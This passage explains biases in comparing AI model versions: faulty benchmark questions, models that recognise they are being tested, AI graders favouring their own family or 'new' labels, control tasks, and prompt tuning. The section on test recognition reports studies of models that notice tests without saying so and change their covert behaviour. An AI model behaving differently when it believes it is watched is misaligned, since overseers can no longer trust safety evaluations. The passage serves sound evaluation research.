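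Removing faulty questions can bias the comparison if the evaluator looks for them only among one version's failures. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 100 are faulty. The versions do equally well on the other 900, and each passes a random half of the faulty ones. The evaluator checks every question the new version failed and removes the 50 faulty ones. The new version passed all 50 of the faulty questions that remain, while the old version passed about 25. The new version now leads by about 2.6 points, although the two are equally good. Checking every question that either version failed would avoid this bias.

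Reviewing only failures also misses questions that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Software agents and a researcher found that 200 of its 731 public tasks were broken, and engineers who reviewed the suspect tasks counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

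The best pass rate on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 144 failures. The first review identified 200 broken tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. About 30 of the 200 had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults, such as missing requirements. The model may have guessed those requirements, inferred them from nearby code or remembered them from training, and the pass rate would be the same in each case.

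An audit should therefore cover a sample of the questions that both versions passed, as well as those that either version failed. The auditors should finish before they learn how each removal would affect the comparison. As with dropping stable questions, the average score on the remaining questions no longer describes the original test. Reviewing questions one at a time also won't reveal a badly balanced set, such as the prime-number test that contained only primes.

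### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and how often they do this can change during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Suppose two versions with those rates both misbehave on 10% of tasks when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. Their measured misbehaviour rates would be 9.8% and 7.9%, so the later version would look nearly 2 points safer even if it were no safer in ordinary use. If recognising a test only halved the misbehaviour, the false improvement would be about 0.9 points, and if it had no effect, there would be no bias.

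Studies disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. In one earlier study, researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal signs of test recognition, and safety-relevant behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. The work by Apollo and OpenAI found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, but a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found that similar edits had small effects at most. An evaluator therefore can't assume how large the bias is, or even that it makes the newer version look safer.

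It is also difficult to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed the open-weight OLMo 3 models through training. At each stage, they collected 3,000 answers to prompts from an honesty test, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 0 (no sign of recognition) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers rated above 0 rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 6.1% at the end.

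Nearly all of that increase consisted of answers rated 1 (a weak or ambiguous sign). The share rated 2 or 3 fell from about 0.5% to 0.1% (roughly 16 answers to four). Whether recognition increased therefore depends on the lowest rating the evaluator counts as recognition, and there are too few clear cases to support much of a conclusion.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for signs of test recognition in the activations of six models. A simple calculation on the activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But for individual prompts, the correlation between this measure and what the models wrote never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction in the activations did about as well. Either measure could miss recognition that the other detects.

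Anthropic's reports show the same difficulty with commercial models. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Opus 4.6 did so less often than Opus 4.5, but according to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic also reports that the later Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 recognised tests at significant rates but did not always say so. If a new version mentions being in a test less often, that is therefore weak evidence that it recognises fewer tests.

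Evaluators should measure how often each version recognises that it is being tested, using written signals and, where they have access, internal ones. Similar rates are reassuring but don't guarantee equal biases, because the two versions may react differently to recognising a test. Evaluators can also make recognition harder by building tests from real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed old coding tasks to compare Sol and Astra.

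### Graders that prefer one version

When an AI model grades the answers, its preferences can become part of the measured difference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers written by a separate model from each family, so no judge assessed its own work.

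Awuni and colleagues measured how much a judge favours its own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and across all four families the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The more natural calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, confuses bias with quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge favours Qwen by 16.0 points and the Yi judge slightly disfavours Yi, but Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's the worst.

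Two versions of one model belong to the same family, so much of a judge's preference for that family should cancel, but it may not cancel completely. In one study, judges tended to favour text that they found easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A new version that had learned to write more like the judge could therefore score higher without giving better answers. However, the study didn't test successive versions, its judges were compressed copies of older models, and more than half of their verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places.

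The direction of the bias can also differ between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than their quality justified, that two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and that Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Subtracting the same correction from every judge's scores would therefore make some comparisons worse.

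Version labels can influence a grader too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six AI judges pairs of answers, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the "new" label. On creative writing, the shift ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the judges never mentioned the dates in their explanations, so reading those explanations would not have exposed the bias.

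A label of 1950 is more extreme than an old version number, and these judges are no longer current, but hiding the labels takes almost no effort. The grader should see no version names, dates or file names, and the evaluator should remove any sentence in which a model identifies itself. Blinding can't hide style, so a second grader from another model family and a sample of human judgements are worth adding. If the new version leads by 5 points with one grader and by 1 with another, at least one of those figures contains a bias of 2 points or more.

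### Tasks that should not change

A control task is one on which the evaluator has good reason to expect no difference between the versions. If the new version does worse on it anyway, something other than the ability under test may have affected the scores. For example, a control task can detect a harness that works well with the old version and badly with the new one. The fixed control model in the section on hosted models detects changes in the test between dates, but it can't detect this problem because its scores don't depend on how the harness works with the new version.

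The most useful control tasks are often very easy, such as copying a given answer into the required format. Both versions should score close to 100%, so a lower score for one of them suggests that the scoring software is misreading that version's answers. A check like this might have explained why Kübler and colleagues' uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model scored close to zero on MATH.

Subtracting the control result from the main result is riskier. Suppose that after an update, a programming score falls by 3 points and an arithmetic score, used as the control, falls by 2. Subtraction leaves a 1-point drop, which reflects the update's real effect on programming only if the bias is equally large on both tasks and the update had no real effect on arithmetic. Updates often have side effects, so the second assumption may fail. The subtraction also adds noise, just as subtracting a control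 model's change does.

A control task also has to expose the versions to the same possible faults as the real tasks. The older ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped messages only after the history reached 175,000 characters. A control made up of short questions would never reach that limit, so both versions could get full marks while the harness was distorting the results of the long games. For tests of agents, at least one control should therefore be as long as the real tasks but trivial at each step.

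### Fixed or tuned prompts

Evaluators disagree about whether to give both versions the same prompt or to find the best prompt for each, and the choice can change the result. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single small alteration to the prompts, such as extra spaces or typing errors, changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that the best-performing prompts raised average accuracy by 6% and altered the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Some models gained much more than others, so the original prompts had lowered some models' scores more than others'.

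The case for a fixed prompt is that only the model changes, so the difference in scores comes from how the models respond to that prompt. A business faces the same situation when its provider replaces a model overnight and its prompts stay the same.

Using the same prompt for both versions can favor the old one, because a team may have spent months adjusting the prompt to suit it. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the best prompt templates don't carry over from one model to another, even within a family. A new version can therefore lose points on the old prompt that a few hours of rewriting would recover.

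*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues for tuning the prompt for each model when choosing one for an application. In its experiments, the rankings with tuned prompts agreed only weakly with the rankings with default prompts (below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). OpenAI similarly recommends testing with the harness settings from its own products. OpenAI has an interest in the results of such tests, but customers do use those settings.

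An invented example shows how both sides can be right:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuned for the old version | 70% | 68% | −2 points |
| Prompt tuned for the new version | 66% | 73% | +7 points |
| Each version with its own prompt | 70% | 73% | +3 points |

A business that can't change its prompts should expect to lose 2 points by upgrading, while one willing to rewrite them should expect to gain 3. The 7-point gain is real but matters to almost nobody, because few people would run the old version with a prompt written for the new one. A developer who published only that figure would give a misleading impression of the upgrade, even though both versions were tested with the same prompt.

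Tuning one version more than the other can also bias the comparison. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated rankings of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults was enough to distort the leaderboard.

Even useless tuning can raise a score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the new version and reports the best result. On the 1,000-question test from the section on statistics, where each version has either a 95% or a 5% chance of answering each question correctly, the best of the 20 runs would score about 1.3 points too high on average. If the old version had only one attempt, this would add about 1.3 points to the new version's apparent advantage. To prevent this, the evaluator should give each version the same number of attempts, choose the prompts on separate practice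 questions, and use the real test only once.

For a regression test before a routine update, the fixed prompt is more useful because it shows how the update will affect existing users. Tuning the prompt for the new version matters more when a developer needs to know whether that version has a dangerous ability. People who want to misuse the model will adapt their prompts to it, so a test that uses only the old version's prompts could underestimate what they can achieve.
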